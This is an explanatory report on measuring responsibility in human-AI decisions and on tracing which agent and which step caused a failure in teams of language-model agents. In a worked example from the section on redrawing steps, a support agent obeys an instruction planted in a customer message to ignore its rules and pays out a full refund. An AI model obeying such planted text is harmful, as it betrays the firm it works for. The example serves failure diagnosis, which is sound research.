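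### What people did with the light

Douer and Meyer tested these predictions on students at Tel Aviv University. In the first experiment, 60 students judged rectangles that stood for factory items. The experimenters varied the overlap between the long and short rectangles to give half the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student judged 100 items with a weak warning light and 100 with a strong one, and learned after each item whether the decision was right. The first 50 items with each light were mainly practice. In the second experiment, 30 students with a sensitivity of 1 worked with two strong lights, one set to match the students' payoffs and the other set to miss almost no defects.

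The measured share comes from applying the formula to what the students did. Felt responsibility is their average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, to three questions about how much they had relied on themselves.

| Student's sensitivity | Light | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
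| 2.3 | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | Strong, same payoffs | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | Strong, misses few defects | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, the predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, and the measured shares and felt responsibility have a correlation of 0.94. The model is therefore good at predicting which arrangement gives people a larger share. It is much worse at predicting the size of that share when the machine is far better than the person. In that case, which matters most for strong AI, the students' share was more than three times the prediction.

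This happened because the students relied too much on their own judgment. In the second experiment, students with the strong, matching light placed their cutoffs about 1 standard deviation from the midpoint, when the best distance was 1.95. By the model's formulas, someone with those cutoffs overrules the light on about 10% of items instead of the 1.6% that would be best, and about 60% of those changes are mistakes. In the first experiment, the weaker students and the strong light together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the light alone had 2.3, so these students would have done better to copy the light without looking at the item. The extra 34 percentage points of human share came largely from changes that made the decisions worse.

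The students' sense of how much they had contributed depended more on how good they thought the light was than on how much they had actually contributed. An employee's claim to have been "in charge" or "just pressing the button" is therefore weak evidence of how much that employee contributed, even if such claims are roughly right on average.

### How far people follow current AI advice

Unlike a warning light, a language model can give reasons and hold a conversation. Recent experiments have found much more deference to language models, although the figures depend heavily on what the experimenters counted.

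In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles. About two-thirds could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, chosen at random. Participants who consulted it gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. These rates overstate its influence, because people without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, and the wrong answers were ones that people tend to come up with by themselves.

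Because the AI was randomly set to be right or wrong, comparing the two cases gives a cleaner measure of its influence. Participants with access to the AI solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, counting puzzles on which they didn't consult it. The gap would have been 100 points if everyone had copied the AI and zero if everyone had ignored it, so the actual gap of 39.5 points was about 40% of the largest possible effect.

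If we apply Douer and Meyer's formula to the same results, counting only whether the AI and the participant were right, the human share is about 88%. Much of the remaining entropy comes from differences between puzzles and between people, but the formula attributes all of it to the human. The human share can therefore be nearly 90% even when the AI determines whether the human is right in about two cases out of five.

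Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, used a similar design for a decision without a correct answer. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two portfolios, a cautious one from GPT-4o or an aggressive one from GPT-4 Turbo, and could revise their own. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. Most participants (81%) made changes, and those who did moved about halfway towards the advice. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

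Forecasters in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gave somewhat more weight to AI. When they saw one AI forecast, their final forecasts fit a weighted average of their own first forecast and the AI's, with a weight of 0.65 on a company's AI or 0.55 on a personal one. When they saw both, about a third of the weight stayed on their own first forecast. But a different calculation, based on how far each person moved from their first forecast, gave the personal AI a weight of only 0.41.

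Recording a first answer, as these forecasters and the pension savers did, is a simple way to tell influence from agreement. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used it to study how people learn whether to trust an AI. In one of their experiments, students talked to GPT-4.5 about four reasoning questions. The AI then argued against an answer that the student had got right and was, on average, 95% sure of. The experimenters varied whether the AI had been right or wrong in the earlier conversations and whether the students had found out:

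| | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% switched | 21% switched |
| Students did not learn them | 38% switched | 48% switched |

The difference in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the AI's influence. In many deployed systems, users get feedback late or never. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

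The students in the factory task trusted the light too little even though they had feedback after every item, so a lack of feedback does not explain it. The form of the advice may be part of the reason. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a bare statement of the AI's answer, the proportion who switched fell from 42% to 17%.

Incentives help somewhat. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to mostly wrong advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Participants rewarded for accuracy consulted the AI less and overruled it more, but still seldom admitted ignorance.

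People are not always more influenced by advisers they trust more, so surveys of trust can't replace measurements of behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But the donations of people advised by an AI were no different from those of people who had talked to a human or received no advice.

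### Shares that change while people learn

For the ResQu formula, Douer and Meyer assume that the system is *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time, and that a long enough record shows its typical behaviour. But the probabilities do change while people are learning about an AI. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that was always wrong won 56% of the disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Fatigue, staff turnover and model updates would also change the share. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly to see whether it settles, which works only if it does so before the firm next updates its AI.

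The assumption of a rational user is easier to drop, since the formula does not need it. An analyst with enough records can measure the share directly, as the experimenters did with the students. Only predictions made before a system goes into use rely on this assumption. They are still a useful benchmark, because a measured share far above the predicted one suggests that people are overruling a machine they should trust more.

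### A dairy operator with a share of zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors reports a full tank as empty. The operators estimated that about 90% of the time they could tell for themselves whether a tank was empty.

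This is not enough to justify overruling the sensor, because 99.975% of its alarms are correct. Even when the operator believes the tank still has milk, the probability that it is empty is 99.8%. Going to look costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alarm is correct, and flushing a full tank costs 5,040. When the operator believes the tank is full, the expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for obeying. The best policy is always to obey, which makes the operator's share zero.

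Unlike the doctor with the unused AI, the operator cannot fairly object to this zero as a description of influence. The operator's opinion is usually correct, but under this policy it never affects the tank. However, as with a seldom-used veto, a low share does not mean the operator lacks the power to intervene.

Douer and colleagues asked five employees about a case in which the operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator rated the operator's responsibility as low, while the shift supervisor and the managers held the operator fully responsible. The researchers call the ratings anecdotal and compare them to a known tendency to blame people more than their circumstances. But the supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier, also complained that the operator could have asked. The model allows only two responses, obeying the alarm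 or climbing the tank. If asking had cost less than about 11 shekels and the supervisor reliably knew the answer, the best policy would have been to ask about every tank the operator believed to be full, and the operator's share would not have been zero.

The employees were also judging one incident, whereas the model averages over all alarms. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later introduced measures for single past events, which belong with the methods in the next section.

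### Does a human in the loop contribute?

Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They argue that as machines improve, a rational person will increasingly follow them, until the human is there only to satisfy a rule and take the blame. In their model, it makes no difference whether the human has to approve each action or can only stop it, because the same person gets the same information either way. That result doesn't account for time and effort. A busy reviewer who has to step in to stop an action may well stop fewer actions than one who has to approve each one.

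The first half of the argument is sound. Someone who always follows the machine's recommendation adds nothing to the choice of action, whatever their formal role, and the recent experiments suggest that many people nearly always follow it without checking whether the machine is reliable. Rules that require human oversight, discussed in a later section, can't by themselves ensure that the human contributes to the decision.

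A person with a small share may still contribute much of value. When an AI proposes refunds in half of all cases and a human approves 99% of them, the human's ResQu share is about 4%. The share is the same whether the human stops refunds at random or stops every fraudulent refund and no others. Conversely, the students with the strong warning light had a share of 46% and made the decisions worse. To find out whether the human is worth having, a firm has to compare the errors or losses with and without that person, as in the example of the shop whose AI and buyer both steadied its stock.

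The model suggests that a human would be useful if they had evidence the machine lacks. The loan officers in Zhejiang can get such evidence by interviewing applicants, but a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of the file has none.

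## Responsibility for one particular outcome

In the refund example, a human who approves 99% of the time has a total index of 2%. Suppose the AI proposes a refund, the human rejects it, and the customer complains. The human alone decided this case, since the refund would have gone out if the human had approved it. The AI has a Shapley effect of 98.5% but did nothing to bring about the refusal. The human's index is low because it averages over all cases, and the human rejects only 1% of them. A complaint, a lawsuit or an accident inquiry is about one case, so it needs a different kind of measure.

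### The fewest changes that would make an agent decisive

An outcome *counterfactually depends* on an agent's action if it would not have happened had the agent acted differently. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this "but-for" test perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where courts decide who must pay for an injury. The test works well for a 6–5 vote, because any of the six voters in the majority could have reversed the result. But no single voter could have reversed an 11–0 vote, so by this test no voter caused the result.

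*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) instead measures how far each agent was from being decisive. Let N be the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent's action. The agent's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N + 1), or 0 if the action was not a cause. After an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides to make it 6–5 and a given voter decisive, so N is 5 and that voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

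| Vote | Other voters who must switch | Degree of each winning voter | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.8 |

Voters on the losing side have a degree of responsibility of 0. The degrees do not add up to a fixed total, so they cannot serve as shares of a bill, but they match the common view that a voter is less responsible for a landslide than for a win by one vote.

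The degrees also depend on what counts as one agent. Suppose six of the eleven reviewers in a unanimous vote are copies of one AI model. If we count them as six agents, every reviewer has a degree of 1/6. If we count them as one agent with six votes, the model has a degree of 1 and each of the five humans has 0, because the model's votes settle the result whatever the humans do. Halpern gives a similar example with two voters who control 8 votes and 3 votes. If the larger voter can split its votes, the smaller one has a degree of 1/2, as it would even with one vote against 1,000. He concedes that the definition is naive and suggests alternatives, such as 1/2ᴺ, which would lower the degree after an 11–0 vote to 1/32.

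A harder problem arises when one cause takes effect before another that would have produced the same outcome. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw is not a cause under the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2, since her throw would have been decisive if Billy had not thrown, and they give Billy 0. This result requires a model that includes whose rock hit the bottle, because both get 1/2 if the model includes only who threw.

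The same thing happens in teams of AI agents when a backup steps in for an agent that fails. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording and replaying such teams, removes an agent from the replay while holding the others to what they actually did, so the backup cannot step in. Because no other agent's action changes, N would always be 0, and the formula would give every cause a degree of 1. *HANSARD* therefore reports how many agents it had to hold fixed, but does not convert that number into a degree of responsibility.

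An agent's degree of responsibility does not depend on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an agent's *degree of blame* as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible, weighted by their probabilities. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, while each has a degree of blame of 1/10. One can also calculate blame from what an agent should have known. A doctor who had never heard of a drug's dangerous side effect gets no blame based on what the doctor believed, but may get a great deal based on what the doctor should have known if the side effect was well documented.

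### Following one action to the outcome

The voters acted all at once, but when agents take turns, changing one action can change what everyone does afterwards. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) studies how the effect of a single action travels through a recorded series of decisions. It uses a structural model in which each agent's action depends on the current state and noise, and each new state depends on the previous state, the agents' actions and noise.

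Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. At step 10 the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually failed. If the clinician had chosen vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead, the estimated probability of success would have been 82%. To explain this effect, the method compares three outcomes:

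- Y₀ is what actually happened.
- Y₁ is what would have happened under the other treatment, with the patient, the AI and the clinician all responding to it.
- Y₂ is what would have happened if the patient had received the original treatment, but the AI and the clinician had later acted as they would have after the other one.

The effect then splits into two parts:

Y₁ − Y₀ = (Y₂ − Y₀) + (Y₁ − Y₂)

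Y₂ − Y₀ is the part that passes through later agents, and Y₁ − Y₂ is the part that passes through the environment (here, the patient's body). In practice, the method averages Y₁ and Y₂ over all noise values that fit the record. In the example, 0.374 of the 0.82 passes through the AI and the clinician, and 0.446 through the patient.

The analyst then divides the agents' part by Shapley value. A group's value is the effect that remains when only that group's later actions change and everyone else repeats their recorded actions. The analyst divides the environment's part by intrinsic contributions, calculating for each point in time how much the variance of the difference between Y₁ and Y₂ falls once the noise at that point is known, given all earlier noise. Because the noise is already ordered in time, there is no need to average over orders. In the example, almost all of the environment's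 part goes to the patient's state at step 13.

The split between agents and environment also follows a fixed order, with the agents first, so any interaction between the two counts toward the environment's share. The 46% and 54% in the sepsis example therefore partly reflect this convention.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In one, a grid world, a language model instructs two trained agents to collect and deliver objects. When the researchers made one agent pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model told it to deliver the object to a different place. The method attributed all of the agents' part of the effect to the agent carrying the object and none to the language model, even though the carrier changed its route because of the new instruction. It did so because an instruction has no effect unless someone acts on it. Changing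 the language model's instruction instead produced the same total effect, all of it through the carrier's response. The scores show which agents passed an effect on, and an inquiry should not read them as shares of blame.

In the sepsis simulator, the researchers generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 80 percentage points. The sum of the separate effects through the AI and through the clinician differed from the agents' part by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley values always added up to it. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician's trust in the AI increased, reaching zero at complete trust. The researchers also examined the environment's part for 437 actions, and in most cases a few moments accounted for most of the effect.

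No real clinicians took part, and the results rely on an assumption that records cannot confirm. As with the loan officer who tosses a coin, different models can fit the same record but give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. The researchers assume that, in all circumstances, a higher noise value never produces a result lower in a chosen ranking. They reached similar conclusions in the sepsis simulator with five other randomly chosen rankings, but acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

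They also suggest how the method could refine blame. A clinician may be able to predict how a patient will respond to a treatment but not how a new version of the AI will respond. Leaving out the part of the effect that travels through the AI would reduce the clinician's blame in the example to 73.5%. The method cannot determine whether the clinician should have known how the AI would respond.

### Blame for how agents behave

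In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) ask how blame should be divided among the members of a team. They divide the gap between the best result the team could expect and the result it can expect given how its members behave. They show that no method can satisfy all four of efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom (which they call invariance) and *performance monotonicity*. Performance monotonicity requires that an agent never get more blame for behaving in a way that improves the result, if the others behave as before.

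The Shapley value satisfies the three axioms but can violate performance monotonicity. Suppose an AI chooses between an ambitious plan, worth 10 if a human checks it and nothing otherwise, and a safe plan, worth 2 either way. The human never checks.

| AI's plan | Result | Shortfall from 10 | AI's blame | Human's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Safe | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

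The safe plan is the AI's best choice when its human colleague is careless, but switching to it raises the AI's blame from 1 to 4, because the safe plan also rules out the outcome worth 10 that the human could have secured by checking. A developer who trained AI agents to minimize this kind of blame would reward them for the worse result.

Blaming each agent only for what it could have improved alone avoids this problem, but the total blame can then be more or less than the shortfall. Under the ambitious plan, the AI alone could have improved the outcome by 2 and the human alone by 10, so the blame adds up to 12 for a shortfall of 10. Under the safe plan, neither could have improved the outcome alone, so neither is blamed for the shortfall of 8.

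Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called *average participation*. The total blame is the average of what different groups of agents could have gained by acting better. This usually leaves part of the shortfall unassigned, but an agent's blame never rises when that agent improves the result, as long as the same agents could still make a difference. They also propose that uncertainty about how an agent behaves should never increase its blame, based on the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, methods that assigned more total blame were usually more sensitive to this uncertainty.

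These rules assign blame based on how agents tend to behave, so an agent with a bad habit gets the same blame after a lucky run as after a disaster. An inquiry into one event therefore still has to establish what happened.

### What a person could reasonably have done

In 2011 the bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through unauthorized trading. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer use the case to ask whether people should always be held responsible for ignoring a warning that turns out to be right. The retrospective version of their model has two measures for single events in which a person chose the action. If the system acted without the person, as in automatic emergency braking, the person's contribution is zero.

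One measure is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of how likely each possible situation was: one from the system's output alone, one from the person's own evidence alone, and one that combines them in the best possible way. If D is a standard measure of the distance between two such estimates, then

Human share = D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, human)]

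The other measure, *reasonability*, compares the expected payoff of the chosen action with that of the best available action. It equals e^(chosen action's expected payoff − best action's expected payoff), so the best action always scores 100%.

In their worked example, one case in five is a signal, such as a fraudulent payment. The system reports a signal, and its report alone would put the probability of one at 72%. The person's own evidence alone would put it at 1%, and the best combined estimate is 8%. The person dismisses the warning, but the warning turns out to be correct. The person's share of the information was 79%, and the reasonability of dismissing the warning was 100%, because dismissing it had an expected payoff of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for acting on it. The person's degree of responsibility for the loss is 1, since acting on the warning would have avoided it, so an inquiry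 based only on the outcome would have blamed someone for a decision that was right given the evidence.

These measures require the system's error rates, the frequency of signals, the payoffs, and a record of what the person saw. That record is often missing after an accident. Reasonability also depends on the units of the payoffs. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the slightly worse of two actions scores 78%. If we counted the same payoffs in units a tenth of the size, that action would score about 9%.

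*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes simpler rules for systems in which an AI decides when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a human. An error is *avoidable* if a human working alone would not have made it, and *inevitable* otherwise. The AI and the people who designed its flagging mechanism are responsible for every avoidable error and for inevitable errors that the AI did not flag. The human is responsible for inevitable errors that the AI flagged.

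They tried the rules on chest X-rays, with a weaker AI model as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor:

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | AI and designers |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | AI and designers |
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | Human |

The AI and its designers are thus held responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, although asking the doctor would have prevented only 73. Qi and colleagues defend this by arguing that an AI should always allow that a human might be able to help. That is a rule about how an AI should behave. Under the but-for test, the AI's failure to flag would not count as a cause of the other 83 errors.

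The rules need little information beyond what the human would have decided alone, which is easy to find out when a computer model stands in for the human. They also have no separate category for a doctor who would have been right alone but adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis after seeing it in a flagged case. The rules count this error as avoidable, so they assign all the responsibility to the AI and its designers. This type of error could be common, given how often people follow bad AI advice.

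### Narrowing another road user's options

Accidents between vehicles, robots and pedestrians leave little time for advice, and inquiries may have only a record of how everyone moved. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how much one road user restricts another's safe choices. Let V be the size of the set of accelerations that the other road user could choose without a collision in the next few moments. Then

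Feasible action-space reduction = (V if the agent had moved as expected − V given its actual move) / (V if the agent had moved as expected)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A robot that cut across a pedestrian's path scored 0.3, because it removed 30% of the pedestrian's safe options. The pedestrian slowed down, gave the robot 10% more options, and scored −0.1.

The measure assigns responsibility for each party's damage separately. In another example, one vehicle speeds up behind a second, which brakes lightly, and they collide. The rear vehicle removed half of the front vehicle's safe options, so George and colleagues conclude that the two are equally responsible for the damage to the front vehicle. The front vehicle removed a fifth of the rear vehicle's safe options, so they conclude that the rear vehicle is mostly responsible for its own damage.

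The method needs positions, speeds, the range of possible moves and a standard for the expected move. It does not need probabilities or anyone's intentions, and it also works for near misses. But the result depends on the standard, which in most of the examples is that agents should keep their speed and direction. Under that standard, a vehicle that slows down at a crossing can score as more assertive than one that speeds up, because it stays in the way for longer.

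The 2025 version fails when either of two agents alone would be enough to cause the harm. If two vehicles close in on a stationary one from both sides, neither would have freed it by moving as expected, so both score 0. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each 1/2. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) solve this by replacing the moves of whole groups at once. In their simulation of a robot crossing the paths of seven pedestrians, the individual scores showed the robot restricting only three of them, while the group scores showed that it helped to restrict all seven.

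George and colleagues then rank agents in tiers. The top tier contains agents who restrict someone on their own or as part of a smallest possible group. Lower tiers contain agents whose influence appears only once those in higher tiers also move as expected. In the robot example, the tiers agreed closely with a ranking by Shapley value. The rank correlation was at least 0.93 for every person affected and for the robot. Tiers can require fewer simulated alternatives than Shapley values but don't give each agent's share of responsibility, so George and colleagues suggest using Shapley values to divide penalties.

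### One crash, several answers

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes a crash that is useful for comparing these methods. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. Braking would have stopped car 1 in time with a probability of 80%, and car 2 with a probability of 40%. Either car could have prevented the crash by stopping.

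Mu and Najib give each group of cars a value equal to the probability of a crash if that group acts as it did and the other cars do their best to prevent one. The values are 1 for both cars, 0.6 for car 1 alone, 0.2 for car 2 alone and 0.12 for neither. Shapley's formula then gives car 1 a responsibility of 0.64 and car 2 a responsibility of 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because it is the probability that they would have slid into each other even if both had braked.

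We can apply the other methods to the same crash:

| Method | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility, averaged over whether the brakes would have worked | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fall in the probability of a crash if this car had braked | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mu and Najib's Shapley division | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Reduction in the other car's options, if cars should keep their speed | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction in the other car's options, if cars should brake | 0.64 | 0.24 |

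There is a 32% probability that either car could have stopped in time. Chockler and Halpern then give each car full responsibility, while Mu and Najib split it equally, and this is the only reason their figures differ. Triantafyllou and colleagues would decompose the total effect, which is the fall in the probability of a crash. Here, all of that effect comes through the environment, because nobody acts after the cars fail to brake.

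Feasible action-space reduction gives the most varied results. If the standard is to keep one's speed, both cars met it and neither is responsible. If the standard is to brake, and each car can only brake or not brake, the average scores match Mu and Najib's. The match is a coincidence, because if each car could brake either gently or hard, with the same probability of stopping, car 1's score would fall to 0.59 while Mu and Najib's figures would stay the same.

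The two methods for people working with machines require more details about the scenario. Suppose car 1 could have handed control to a human driver but did not. Under Qi and colleagues' rules, the AI and its designers are responsible whether or not the driver would have stopped in time. Now suppose a human was driving car 1 and ignored a collision alarm. Under Douer and Meyer's measure, ignoring the alarm was fully reasonable if the driver had good evidence that car 2 had already stopped, and almost entirely unreasonable if the driver could see car 2 approaching.

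## Finding the cause of failure in teams of AI agents

A team of language-model agents can keep a complete log of every message, tool call and result. When the team gives a wrong answer or pays out money it should not have, a developer can read the log to see what happened, but still has to decide which agent and which step to fix. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. Many of them use another language model to do it, because a log can run to more than a hundred steps.

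### Reading the log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. In each run, human experts marked the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Finding the right agent was easier than finding the exact step. The best method at the time found the step in about 14% of runs, not much better than guessing.

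By October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had reached 53% accuracy in identifying the step at fault and 72% in identifying the agent. Its method maps which steps used the output of which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant compared two of the rankings at step 16, and the team answered at step 19 that the two had five films in common, when they had six. The assistant had overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table, and the method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

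Most of this gain is in choosing between neighbouring steps, and it is not clear that there is always one right choice. When Deng and colleagues gave the same language model the whole log and asked for the decisive step, it picked the exact step in only 18% of runs but came within three steps in 69%. Their own method came within three steps in 72%.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked the remaining 56%. The experts can reasonably disagree because they have different ideas of how the team of agents should have worked. One may fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another accepts either order.

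Which agent is blamed also depends on how the cause is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent made the decisive error. Under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the checker did, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. Both definitions are sensible, and a developer may want to fix both agents. Chen and colleagues also tested whether fuller logs help, since Who&When records only what the agents wrote, not what they were given to read. On the paper's own set of 220 failed runs, a language model found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases with full logs and in 17% with the agents' outputs alone.

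Researchers can also avoid disputes over the right answer by causing the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes a second benchmark, Who&When Pro, built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80% of the time. But inserted errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that looks at the words of one step at a time and never compares steps. On two of the agent systems in the benchmark, it picked out the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs.

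Models trained on the answers for one of these systems learned a different shortcut, that the agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error. When Xu and Gao filled in reasoning for the later steps, these models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while untrained models lost at most 9. Deng and colleagues did not train their method on the answers, so such shortcuts may not explain their 80%. Even so, finding inserted errors is weak evidence that a method can find natural ones. On another benchmark, a similar word classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but 20% of the natural ones.

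Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to the whole approach. They argue that someone who only reads a finished log cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that happened to accompany it, and that finding out requires changing the step and running the team again.

### Redrawing one step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, developed a way to do this. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so Shah treats a run as a structural model in which each action depends on what the agent has seen so far and on chance. The test of a step works as follows:

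1. Restore the state just before the step, with all earlier actions as they were.
2. Let the same model choose the action again.
3. Let the run continue to the end, with the model making every later decision afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and see how often the failure still occurs.

In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the customer's order, decides to grant the refund, pays it out and confirms the payment. The failure is in the second step, when the agent decides to grant the refund. The money leaves in the third step, but by then the agent is only carrying out that decision.

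Suppose the agent falls for the planted instruction 60% of the time and always issues a refund it has decided on. Redrawing each step then gives these results:

| Step redrawn | Runs that end in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | 40 points |
| Decide to refund | 60% | 40 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup had nothing to do with the refund, but redrawing it has the same 40-point effect as redrawing the decision, because everything after the lookup is redrawn too, including the decision. Any other step before the decision would show the same effect. Shah therefore uses a *point-of-commitment rule*, which takes the cause to be the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. Here that is the decision, because redrawing a later step no longer prevents the refund.

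The step that the rule selects can depend on how many times the developer repeats the test. Suppose that when writing the confirmation, the agent notices and reverses 5% of bad refunds. With 20 repetitions, the developer would expect one reversal, which is too few to rule out an effect of zero, so the rule would still select the decision. With 200, there would be about ten, and the rule would select the confirmation instead. A developer should therefore look at the size of the effects as well as the selected step.

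Redrawing also misses any mistake that the model always makes. If the agent obeyed the planted instruction every time, every repetition would end in a refund, so every step would have a measured effect of zero. Intrinsic contributions have the same limitation for an officer who follows a fixed rule. For such cases, Shah's software can also force a particular action, edit what the agent has read or switch to another model. Deleting the planted instruction and running the agent again would show whether the instruction caused the refund.

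### When a failure needs two bad steps

Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong with probability q whenever the model chooses it afresh, independently of the other. In the run under investigation, both went wrong. If we redraw both, the run fails with probability q², so together the two steps account for a fall of 1 − q² in the probability of failure. The effect of redrawing just one of them depends on what we do with the other:

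| | Effect of each step | If q is close to 0 | If q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other step stays bad | 1 − q | 1 | 0.70 |
| The other step is redrawn too | q − q² | 0 | 0.21 |
| Shapley average of the two | (1 − q²)/2 | 0.5 | 0.455 |

If the model seldom makes either mistake, the total to be explained is about 1, but the separate effects add up to about 2 in the first row and about 0 in the second. Averaging over both orders, as with Shapley effects, gives each step half of the total.

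Shah checked this on a simulated process with a known answer. The expected total was 0.91 for q = 0.3. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two relevant steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. Redrawing one step at a time would have overstated the total. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the first would get the full 0.91 and the second would get 0.70, for a sum of 1.61. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the second step, although correcting either one would have prevented the failure.

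These simulations show that the arithmetic works, but not how well the method finds causes in real agents' runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah tested it only on two artificial processes.

### Substituting a better action

One can also replace the agent's action with a better one instead of letting the agent choose again. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this to test how well language models diagnose failures. A model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. Canale and Soulis then restore the state before that step, carry out the replacement and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. As a placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action, and they subtract its success rate from the replacement's. The placebo is necessary because agents often recover by chance. When they replayed the original action at a randomly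 chosen step, 28% of the continuations succeeded.

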